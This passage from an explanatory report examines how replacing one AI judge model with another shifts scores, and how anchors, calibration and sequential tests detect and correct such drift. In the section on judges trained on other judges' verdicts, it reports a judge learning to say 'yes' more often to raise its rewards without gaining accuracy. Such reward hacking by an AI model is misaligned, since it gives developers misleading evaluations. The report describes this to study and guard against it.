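The panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

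| Version change | Average difference from human scores | Change in severity | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | 45 more lenient | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | 133 stricter | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | 19 stricter | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | 125 more lenient | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
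| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | +30 → −40 | 71 stricter | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were too large to attribute to chance. (Some differ by a point from the averages beside them because of rounding.) Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity without changing agreement with the human scores, but agreement, measured by kappa, also changed detectably in four of the five cases.

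The exception shows why a programme still shouldn't rely on kappa, which doesn't distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. The Llama judge's scores fell by 71 points, taking it from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too strict. It ended up about as far from the human scores as before, and kappa stayed at 0.38.

One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the Brazilian essays but not the English ones, because its provider classed it as a legacy model during the study and cut off access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. Sunkavalli had been sending every judge the same 12 essays at intervals to check for unannounced changes, and all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed. After a withdrawal like this, only stored scores can link the old judge to a new one.

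### What a small set of essays can detect and repair

Sunkavalli then tested some remedies on the Brazilian essays. The registered plan did not include these analyses, so they are more exploratory than the results above.

The simplest remedy is to monitor for shifts by having the new version score 20 essays that the old version has already scored, and testing whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. This doesn't need human scores. In repeated samples, it detected each of the four largest version shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time.

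With 20 essays, the monitor usually missed the 19-point change in Opus. Across the five pairs of versions, the standard deviation of the score difference on individual essays ranged from 47 to 104 points. Even at 47, the standard error with 20 essays is about 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7, and the monitor detected the Opus shift 99% of the time.

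To correct the scores, Sunkavalli calibrated each judge on essays with human scores, by subtracting its average error on those essays from all its other scores. The table gives the typical error on new essays, averaged over the judges:

| Calibration | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average error on 10 essays | 167 |
| Average error on 30 essays | 162 |
| Average error on 100 essays | 160 |
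| Linear equating on 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 30 essays. Equipercentile equating did worse than the simpler methods, with an error of about 178 points, because 100 essays are too few to estimate a whole curve.

This calibration works well for tracking a trend in averages. If Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5 and the writing stayed the same, the average would appear to fall by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline and left a random error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. These errors don't build up over a series of replacements because the human scores remain the reference.

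Calibration works much less well for individual pupils. With a pass mark of 600, essays that passed on the human scores but failed on the Nova Lite judge's made up 56% of the sample. Calibration cut this to 10%, but essays that failed on the human scores and passed on the judge's rose from 1% to 16%. The two still disagreed on 26% of essays, and only some of that disagreement comes from error in the human scores.

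One reason is that a judge's severity can depend on the quality of the essay. Relative to trained raters, judges were harsher on strong writing than on weak writing in two of the four sets of English essays. One set showed no such pattern, and in the other, judges were harsher on weak writing. Severity also changed by up to 0.8 standard deviations for some judges when Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones. A programme that rewrites its rubric therefore has to calibrate again.

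Developers can also put a scored example in the judge's instructions, much as trainers show raters an anchor paper. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that this raised a judge's accuracy at picking the best of four responses by 1 to 2 percentage points. The benefit disappeared once they averaged eight scores per response. They did not test whether examples keep scores steady across versions of the judge. Both work for Composo AI, an evaluation company.

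### Origin, order and resolution

A monitor that tests the average can miss a new judge that is stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, therefore separate three ways in which a judge can change. They treat a judge as a formula that weighs several criteria. With two criteria, it is:

*score = g(weight₁ × soundness + weight₂ × novelty + offset)*

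Here *g* converts the total into a reported score. Suppose the old judge weighs soundness and novelty equally, and compare three possible replacements:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6 |

If only the offset changes, the *origin* of the scale moves, and calibration corrects it. For example, if every proposal gains a point, subtracting one restores the old scores.

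If the weights change, the order changes too. Here the new judge gives novelty 80% of the weight, and B overtakes A. A conversion table can't fix this, because A and C both scored 6.0 under the old judge but score 4.8 and 7.2 under the new one. The programme has to rescore the old work with the new judge or keep using the old judge.

If *g* becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution*, meaning it gives almost everything the same score. Calibration cannot fix this, so the programme should not use the new judge.

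Zhang and Yang tested these ideas on 348 research proposals drawn from machine-learning conference submissions. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so no provider could alter a judge during the study. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors. Twelve were sound, 12 had known flaws, and 24 were ordinary. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores:

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Main failure |
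|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | Origin |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | Resolution |

The study tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher, and the Qwen result refutes it as a general rule. A straight-line conversion could correct Qwen's average score, but it removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed, so the change was not only a uniform shift.

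The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it separated sound anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor had. It failed when converting its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the problem did not occur when the judge scored computer code. A programme therefore has to test a new judge with the programme's own instructions and kind of work.

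Zhang and Yang report that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when the new Mistral judge replaced the old one. This figure deserves little weight because, when most proposals are tied, the top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties. An appendix reports turnover of 34% to 52% across all three version changes. Some turnover is also noise, since 24% to 29% of the top 30% changed when the same Qwen version scored the proposals twice.

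A newer model might also score differently because it knows more, for instance because it has seen the published papers. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gaps between the Qwen versions and between the Gemma versions hardly changed, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones, so a difference in basic knowledge is an unlikely explanation. However, the facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified, and expert notes on those weaknesses might have had a larger effect.

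### Why the anchors misled for Gemma

On the anchors, the new Gemma judge looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter. On the other proposals, the estimated shift was only 0.11, and the true shift could have been zero. Large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. The new judge was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

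With shifts like these, the average depends on which proposals are sampled. Equal numbers from each third would give a shift of about 0.06 towards strictness, but a sample with half its proposals from the weakest third would give about 0.24. A quarter of the anchors were included for their known flaws, and the old Gemma judge had overrated flawed proposals, so the anchors probably exaggerated the overall change.

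The anchors also produced a useless conversion formula. Zhang and Yang fitted it to 24 anchors, all of which the old judge had scored between 6 and 8:

*new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67*

This formula turns a 7 into a believable 5.8 but a 4 into −1.7. On proposals outside the anchors, it widened the average gap between versions from about 0.06 standard deviations to 0.74. Choosing anchors with a wider range of scores would help somewhat. But even with 80 randomly chosen proposals as anchors, the formula usually removed less than two-thirds of the average gap, as expected when the order of the proposals has changed.

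### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose that developers audit a new judge on anchors before using it. This takes about 200 calls to the models, and the developer works through three checks in order:

| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use the new judge |
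| Order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's do when it scores the same work twice | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | Accept-or-reject decisions differ on more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate on the anchors |

For a healthy judge, about 24 anchors usually led to the same conclusion as all 48, provided they included both sound and flawed work. Of the random sets of eight anchors, 62% lacked one or the other, so the developer could not compare the two. Counting identical scores detected the Mistral failure more reliably than measuring the separation between sound and flawed anchors, because Mistral's separation was close to the limit.

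Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two pairs of commercial models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit recommended calibration. The new model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on 220 other proposals, so this time the anchors understated the shift. The two models' accept-or-reject decisions differed on 12.5% of anchors and 33% of the other proposals. Calibration reduced the 33% to 19%, a real but partial improvement.

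The commercial tests left out the order check, which is too strict. In all four version changes with repeat scores, including those for Qwen and GPT, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Applied literally, the check would require rescoring every time, even where Zhang and Yang recommend calibration. It needs a tolerance, such as a maximum share of selection decisions that may change beyond the usual noise.

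### Has the judge changed, or the work?

A developer who knows about a new version can run these checks before switching. But a provider may change a hosted model without notice, and the developer then sees only that live scores have fallen. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses this problem by mixing human-scored anchors into the live work, much as testing programmes use validity responses.

In the main version, the current judge scores one of 200 anchors after every five live items, and Li tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human score. Because the anchors' text and human scores are fixed, a worse product lowers the live scores but doesn't affect this gap, so any change in the gap must come from a change in the judge.

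The quality of the human scores matters less for detecting a change in the judge than for deciding which version is right. Li compares each gap with the average gap at the start, and the same human scores enter both, so on average they cancel out. Poor human scores would make the test noisier but would not make an unchanged judge look different.

The developer looks at the results continually, which rules out an ordinary significance test. Each repeat of a test with a 5% error rate adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated such a test after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on one data set and 67% on another, although nothing had changed.

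Li instead uses a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter:

*new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (starting gap − current gap))*

Li first rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't tend to grow. It then has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the betting continues. Li runs ten such stakes, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches 100. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

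Suppose the judge becomes stricter, the rescaled gap falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the bet is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.05, and the alarm sounds after 95 anchors, or about 475 live items. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the stake's growth, but the test can raise the bet as evidence builds up.

A similar test checks for a fall in the live scores. A stricter judge can set off both alarms, and the live one may sound first. Li therefore waits for a set number of items after a live alarm. If the anchor alarm sounds before that period ends, Li concludes that the judge changed, and otherwise that the work got worse.

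Li tested this on simulated runs of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. One data set contained chatbot responses and the other contained summaries. The table shows how often the method correctly blamed the judge:

| Change in the judge | Anchors | Responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → 3.5 Flash, slightly more lenient | 50, one every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
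| Same change | 200, one every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions, with a 300-item wait | 200, one every 5 items | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

When only the work had changed, the method wrongly attributed the change to the judge in 2 of 60 runs on each data set, well within the 10% limit. It found the decline in 41 of 60 runs for responses and 56 of 60 for summaries, and was inconclusive in most of the rest.

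The 10% limit does not cover the opposite error of attributing a change in scores to the work when the judge has changed. Li claims in the conclusion that it does, but neither the proofs nor the results support this. When there were too few anchors and the judge was artificially made stricter, the method attributed the change to the work in 48 of 60 runs for responses and 58 of 60 for summaries. That error rate depends on how quickly the anchors reveal the change.

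The 10% limit assumes that Li knows the starting gap exactly. Many judges give slightly different scores each time, so the average over 200 anchors has some error. If repeat scores vary by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average would typically be off by about 0.007. A test that ran long enough would wrongly flag this error as a change in the judge. Averaging several scores per anchor at the start would reduce the problem.

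Li also assumes that a change in the judge affects scores on the anchors the same way it affects scores on live work. If a new version became stricter only on answers about computer code, scores on a mixed set of anchors might barely change. And if the judge and the work change at the same time, the method shows only the change in the judge, so the developer has to recalibrate before checking whether the work has declined.

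Li's test needs many more anchors than Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor, partly because it is designed for changes whose timing is unknown and because it draws anchors at random instead of comparing each one with its own earlier score. Where a provider announces new versions, Sunkavalli's paired comparison is faster and cheaper.

### Weaknesses and newer work

Across the three studies, researchers measured 11 replacements on their main material. The new judge was more lenient in six, stricter in four and unclear in one. This is good evidence that replacing a judge often changes severity and that the direction of the change is hard to predict, but 11 replacements are too few to estimate the size of a typical change. Several of the 11 switched to a model of a different size or tier. Sunkavalli also reached every judge through one hosting service, whose software may have contributed to the shifts.

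The human scores for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who scored them. A judge calibrated to those scores copies whatever severity the websites had. Two trained raters scored the English essays, and their scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. The best judges' scores correlated with those of one of these raters at 0.51 to 0.69, so the low correlations on the Brazilian essays are probably due partly to the human scores. Sunkavalli's registration is also weaker than usual, because only the author's own records prove its date.

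None of the three studies seems to have been directly replicated as of early October 2026. The closest related work, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), compared Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax. It measured their accuracy against human verdicts, mostly on which of two responses was better. Moving from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up clearly improved accuracy on two of the four data sets, but no other step reliably improved it on any of them.

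The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable, because two judges that are each right on 75% of pairs could disagree with each other on up to half of them. Yang and colleagues also found that the newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two responses.

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines human comparisons of older models with AI comparisons that include a new one, and proves that adding AI comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in the human scale. The same reasoning applies to Sunkavalli's calibration. If 100 human-scored essays determine a judge's average to within about 6.6 points, having the judge score a million more essays will not make it more accurate. The 110,571 calls in Sunkavalli's study cost only about $460, so for most programmes the main expense will be getting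 enough trustworthy human scores.

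## What the cases share, and how AI judges differ from human raters

Calibrating an AI judge relies on human scores that stay the same while the judge changes. The older practices also rely on something fixed:

| Practice | What it holds fixed | What it detects | What it can miss | Corrects or warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity responses | Responses with agreed scores | Raters who depart from those scores | Small drifts, and drift on borderline work | Warns |
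| Second scoring and backreading | The standard of colleagues or a supervisor | A rater who differs from the others | Drift that everyone shares | Corrects individual scores |
| Many-facet Rasch model | The pool's average severity | Differences between raters | Drift that everyone shares | Corrects |
| Trend rescoring | Earlier essays and their scores | A shift in the whole pool | Small drifts, if the sample is small | Warns, or corrects if used in equating |
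| Equating with anchor items | Repeated questions and their setting | Differences in difficulty between forms | Anchor items that have become easier or harder | Corrects |
| Bridge study | The old version, given to an equivalent group | The average effect of the new version | Different effects on small groups | Corrects |
| Comparable outcomes | The link between earlier results and grades | Easier papers and lenient raters, combined | Real improvement | Corrects |
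| Comparative judgement | Scripts from an earlier year | Differences in quality between years | A bias towards one year's scripts | Corrects |
| Acceptance tests for software | Current raters' scores | An engine that departs from the raters | Drift in the raters, and gaps between two engines that both pass | Warns |
| Anchor checks on AI judges | Work with human scores | A change in the judge | Changes that affect only work unlike the anchors | Warns, or corrects averages if used to calibrate |

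A practice fails when its fixed element changes and nobody notices, as happened when the context of NAEP's reading questions changed in 1986 and that of Florida's anchor items changed in 2006. Equating did not reveal these changes, because a programme can check one fixed reference only against another. Noticing a change is not always enough, since NCES knew about the new tablets in its 2017 writing assessment but could not isolate their effect.

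### Human standards can move too

A developer who collects fresh human scores for each new judge assumes that people still apply the same standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this assumption on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can prefer either answer, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed.

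For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose about as fast when Chen and colleagues compared returning visitors' votes with their own earlier ones, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. But when visitors in 2024 chose between the two answers, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. A stricter standard cancels out in such choices, as it does in comparative judgement.

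The models were fixed, but visitors wrote new prompts each time, and the records don't include their text. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, although controlling for language, subject and estimated difficulty reduced it only to 1.63 points. Most of the drift was common to all the models. For 18 models with many votes, subtracting the monthly changes in other models' pairs cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make a similar correction by mixing already scored work into each new round of human scoring, as in trend rescoring.

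Such drift can leave an AI judge fitted to human ratings out of date. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) fitted an AI evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas, then collected a second round of ratings, using control ideas as anchors between the rounds. People's ratings had shifted, so the evaluator matched a standard that its raters no longer applied.

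### One replacement changes every score

A pool of human raters usually turns over gradually. If a fifth leave in a year and their replacements are 0.3 points stricter, the average score falls by 0.06 points, and the raters who stay provide a link to the previous year. When a developer replaces an AI judge with one that is 0.3 points stricter, the average falls by the full 0.3 points, and no old rater remains in the pool to provide that link.

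When one judge scores every essay, its quirks also affect more people. If one rater in a hundred dislikes essays written as dialogue, about 1% of those essays get lower scores, while a sole judge with the same dislike would lower the scores of all of them.

A sudden shift is easier to detect than a slow one if the developer knows when to look. Because hosted models can change without notice, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a critique of evaluation by language models, recommends that developers keep re-validating their judges. Small changes are hard to find when the developer doesn't know their date. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, a standard method for spotting a change in a stream of data, on the small real shift between two Gemini versions, and it found the shift in only 8% of runs.

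### Why agreement between judges proves less

A panel of judges would reduce the risk if its members made different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges pick the better response in 1,133 pairs. The ten were five open-weight models, each with two sets of instructions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which converts to an equivalent number of independent judges:

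*effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)*

By this formula, ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on about 92% of a set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If two such judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both would be wrong on 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% with a correlation of 0.56. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. A new judge's agreement with the old one is therefore weak evidence that either is right, even if the two come from different companies.

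Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, two judges that each err independently on 5% of pairs will appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers hardly changed the correlation for the ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad reference answers would affect their correlation much less than that of the three accurate judges.

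It is also unclear how much related training contributes to shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In the 2026 study, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models, and being in the same model family mattered on one data set but not on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families is not enough to make errors independent when every judge gets the same instructions.

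Mixing strong and weak judges did more to reduce shared errors. A leading model and a small open-weight model had an average error correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. Human raters who train together also share errors, but none of these studies measured people the same way as AI judges, so the size of the difference is unknown.

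### Anchors in the training data

A human rater who recognises a validity response invalidates the check on that rater only, but if scored anchors get into a widely used training dataset, many later judges could learn them. Suppose a new judge is 0.3 points stricter than the old one but has memorised the agreed scores of 30% of the anchors. It will look only 0.21 points stricter on the full set, so calibration will leave 0.09 points of extra strictness in the reported scores.

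Nobody seems to have tested this by putting scored anchors into a judge's training data, but Zhang and Yang asked judges to identify the research proposals in their study, which came from conference submissions. The new Qwen judge recognised 29% of them and the old one 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding. The recognised proposals were also older and better, and a test that disguised the titles was too imprecise to show whether recognition caused the larger gap.

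Sunkavalli tested for memorised essays by giving each judge the first 150 words and asking it to continue. None of the 22 checks flagged memorisation, although the essays were public. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a judge could have memorised an essay's score without being able to reproduce its text.

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a deliberate leak in *How2Everything*. They trained models on certain web pages up to ten times, then asked them to write instructions for tasks taken from those pages. The larger model's success rate rose from 33% to 39% after one exposure and no further after ten. The effect was modest, but it was measured in the models being evaluated. A judge that had seen an anchor's score would benefit much more directly.

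Anchors are also harder to keep secret with a hosted judge, because the developer has to send the text of every anchor to the provider, though the human scores can stay private.

### Judges trained on other judges' verdicts

Chang and colleagues also trained a small, cheap judge on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. The task was to decide whether a set of instructions contained a failure serious enough to stop someone reaching the goal. On 200 examples that people had labelled, the small judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the human majority 80.5% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0%. Because there were only two possible verdicts, these percentages determine how the errors overlapped:

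| | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge right | 154 | 7 |
| Small judge wrong | 12 | 27 |

The small judge repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors, compared with about 7 expected if their errors had been unrelated. A check that measures agreement with GPT-5 would count all 27 as successes. Passing such a check shows that the new judge applies the same standard as the old one, including its mistakes.

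The table does not prove that the small judge learned the errors from GPT-5. Some examples may have been hard for any judge, or the human majority may have been wrong. There was also no comparison with a small judge trained on human labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that such judges inherit their teacher's biases, but it offers this as general advice rather than as a test result.

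Training without human labels can also make a judge better. In *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a judge explains its verdicts, a copy of the same model scores the explanation, and training rewards the judge for high scores. Accuracy on a human-verified test set rose by 3.9 to 12.9 percentage points for three models. But when the copy gave its scores as yes-or-no answers, in the same format as the judge's verdicts, the model learned to say yes more often, which raised its rewards but not its accuracy. Having the copy score from 0 to 4 fixed most of this. Even then, the copy's scores became less reliable late in training, and Liu and colleagues needed 100 human-verified prompts to decide when to stop.

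*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports that a judge of images and text kept improving on benchmarks through four rounds of training on its own output, so errors do not have to build up from one generation to the next. But neither study tested whether the score scale stayed the same, and a judge can get better at telling good work from bad while becoming stricter.

### Work that outgrows the anchors

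Pupils' essays change slowly, but AI systems can improve a great deal within a year. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects AI judges. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judges then assessed answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

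On the mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers, whichever base model and training method Singh and colleagues used. Retraining on strong answers helped, and the retrained judges still handled the older answers fairly well. Anchors probably need similar updating. A set made entirely of old work could show that a new judge scores old work as before but provide little evidence of how it scores current work, so a developer should keep the old anchors and add new ones.

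New anchors need human scores, which may be hard to get. Anyone can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a judge may have to assess work that few people understand. Even everyday instructions caused trouble in Chang and colleagues' pilot rounds, where many people treated any departure from the reference as a serious failure, or missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Agreement improved a lot after better training and a qualification test. But Chang and colleagues deliberately left tasks that required specialist knowledge out of the 200 examples, so the examples can't show how well the judge handles those tasks.

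### Rerunning an old judge

AI judges also have two large advantages over people. First, every judge can score every item, which Sunkavalli describes as impossible with human raters, so nobody has to estimate severity from a few shared essays. Second, trend rescoring can go in both directions, because a developer can have the new judge score the old work and a stored copy of the old judge score the new work. With people, this year's raters can score last year's essays, but nobody can bring back last year's raters as they were.

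A developer who downloads an open-weight model can keep using the same judge indefinitely if the instructions, settings and software also stay the same. With a hosted model, the developer depends on the provider. Zhang and Yang point out that even a dated version from a provider does not guarantee unchanged weights. A withdrawn judge, like the one Sunkavalli lost, can no longer score new work.

The old judge is mainly useful as a reference. Continuing to use it is only a partial solution, because the results on stronger models' answers suggest that it will get worse at judging current work.

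### A version change, step by step

Suppose a developer scores a product's work from 0 to 100. Judge A was the first generation, judge B is in use now, and judge C is the proposed replacement. The developer has 200 secret anchors with human scores and 1,000 recent pieces of work without them. The average scores are:

| | Anchors | Recent work |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60 | – |
| Judge A | 58 | 63 |
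| Judge B | 61 | 67 |
| Judge C | 55 | 61 |

1. **Refresh the anchors.** People score some recent work for the anchor set, with old anchors mixed in and unmarked. If they now give the old anchors 2 points more than before, the developer subtracts 2 from their new scores.
2. **Check that C still tells good work from bad.** Average error is not enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search for better judging instructions in which a flat 3 out of 5 brought the average error down from 0.96 to 0.92.
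3. **Run B and C in parallel.** C scores the anchors 5 points below the human raters and B scores them 1 point above. Adding 5 to C's scores and subtracting 1 from B's puts both averages for recent work at 66. Without this calibration, the switch would have looked like a fall of 6 points.
4. **Compare C directly with A.** After calibration, A's average for recent work is 65, which is 1 point below C's. If the differences between the two judges' scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of this gap is about 0.8, so it could easily be chance. Small errors from each replacement could otherwise add up as they did in the SAT's chain.
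5. **Decide whether to refuse C.** The developer keeps B if C fails the second step, agrees with people less well than B on the newest anchors, or shifts by clearly different amounts on the anchors and on recent work.

Comparing the shift on the anchors with the shift on recent work also gives some protection against leaks. If C had memorised 30% of the anchor scores, it would look 3.5 points too strict on the anchors instead of 5. Its calibrated average would then be 64.5, compared with 66 for B. With a standard error of about 0.8, that gap is large enough to raise suspicion but not to prove a leak.

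The evidence for the steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Mixing old anchors into new human scoring | Established in testing. For AI, Chen and colleagues removed most of the voters' drift with fixed models rather than fixed answers |
| Keeping anchors secret | Established in testing. Nobody has measured the benefit for AI judges |
| Checking that scores still discriminate | Zhang and Yang caught one failed judge this way, but their thresholds are a proposal |
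| Running judges in parallel and calibrating | Sunkavalli and Zhang and Yang tested it on research data. It repairs averages better than individual scores |
| Comparing directly with the first judge | A proposal, based on the arithmetic of long chains |
| Refusing a new judge | A proposal. Zhang and Yang tested only the diagnosis, on two commercial pairs |

The tests of the diagnosis were also limited. In the second commercial pair, the larger DeepSeek model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one on the anchors, and the rule recommended calibration. Zhang and Yang did not score a wider set of proposals with that pair, so they could not check whether the recommendation was right. They say the rule still needs a field test on a replacement they did not choose, including a switch to a different model family.
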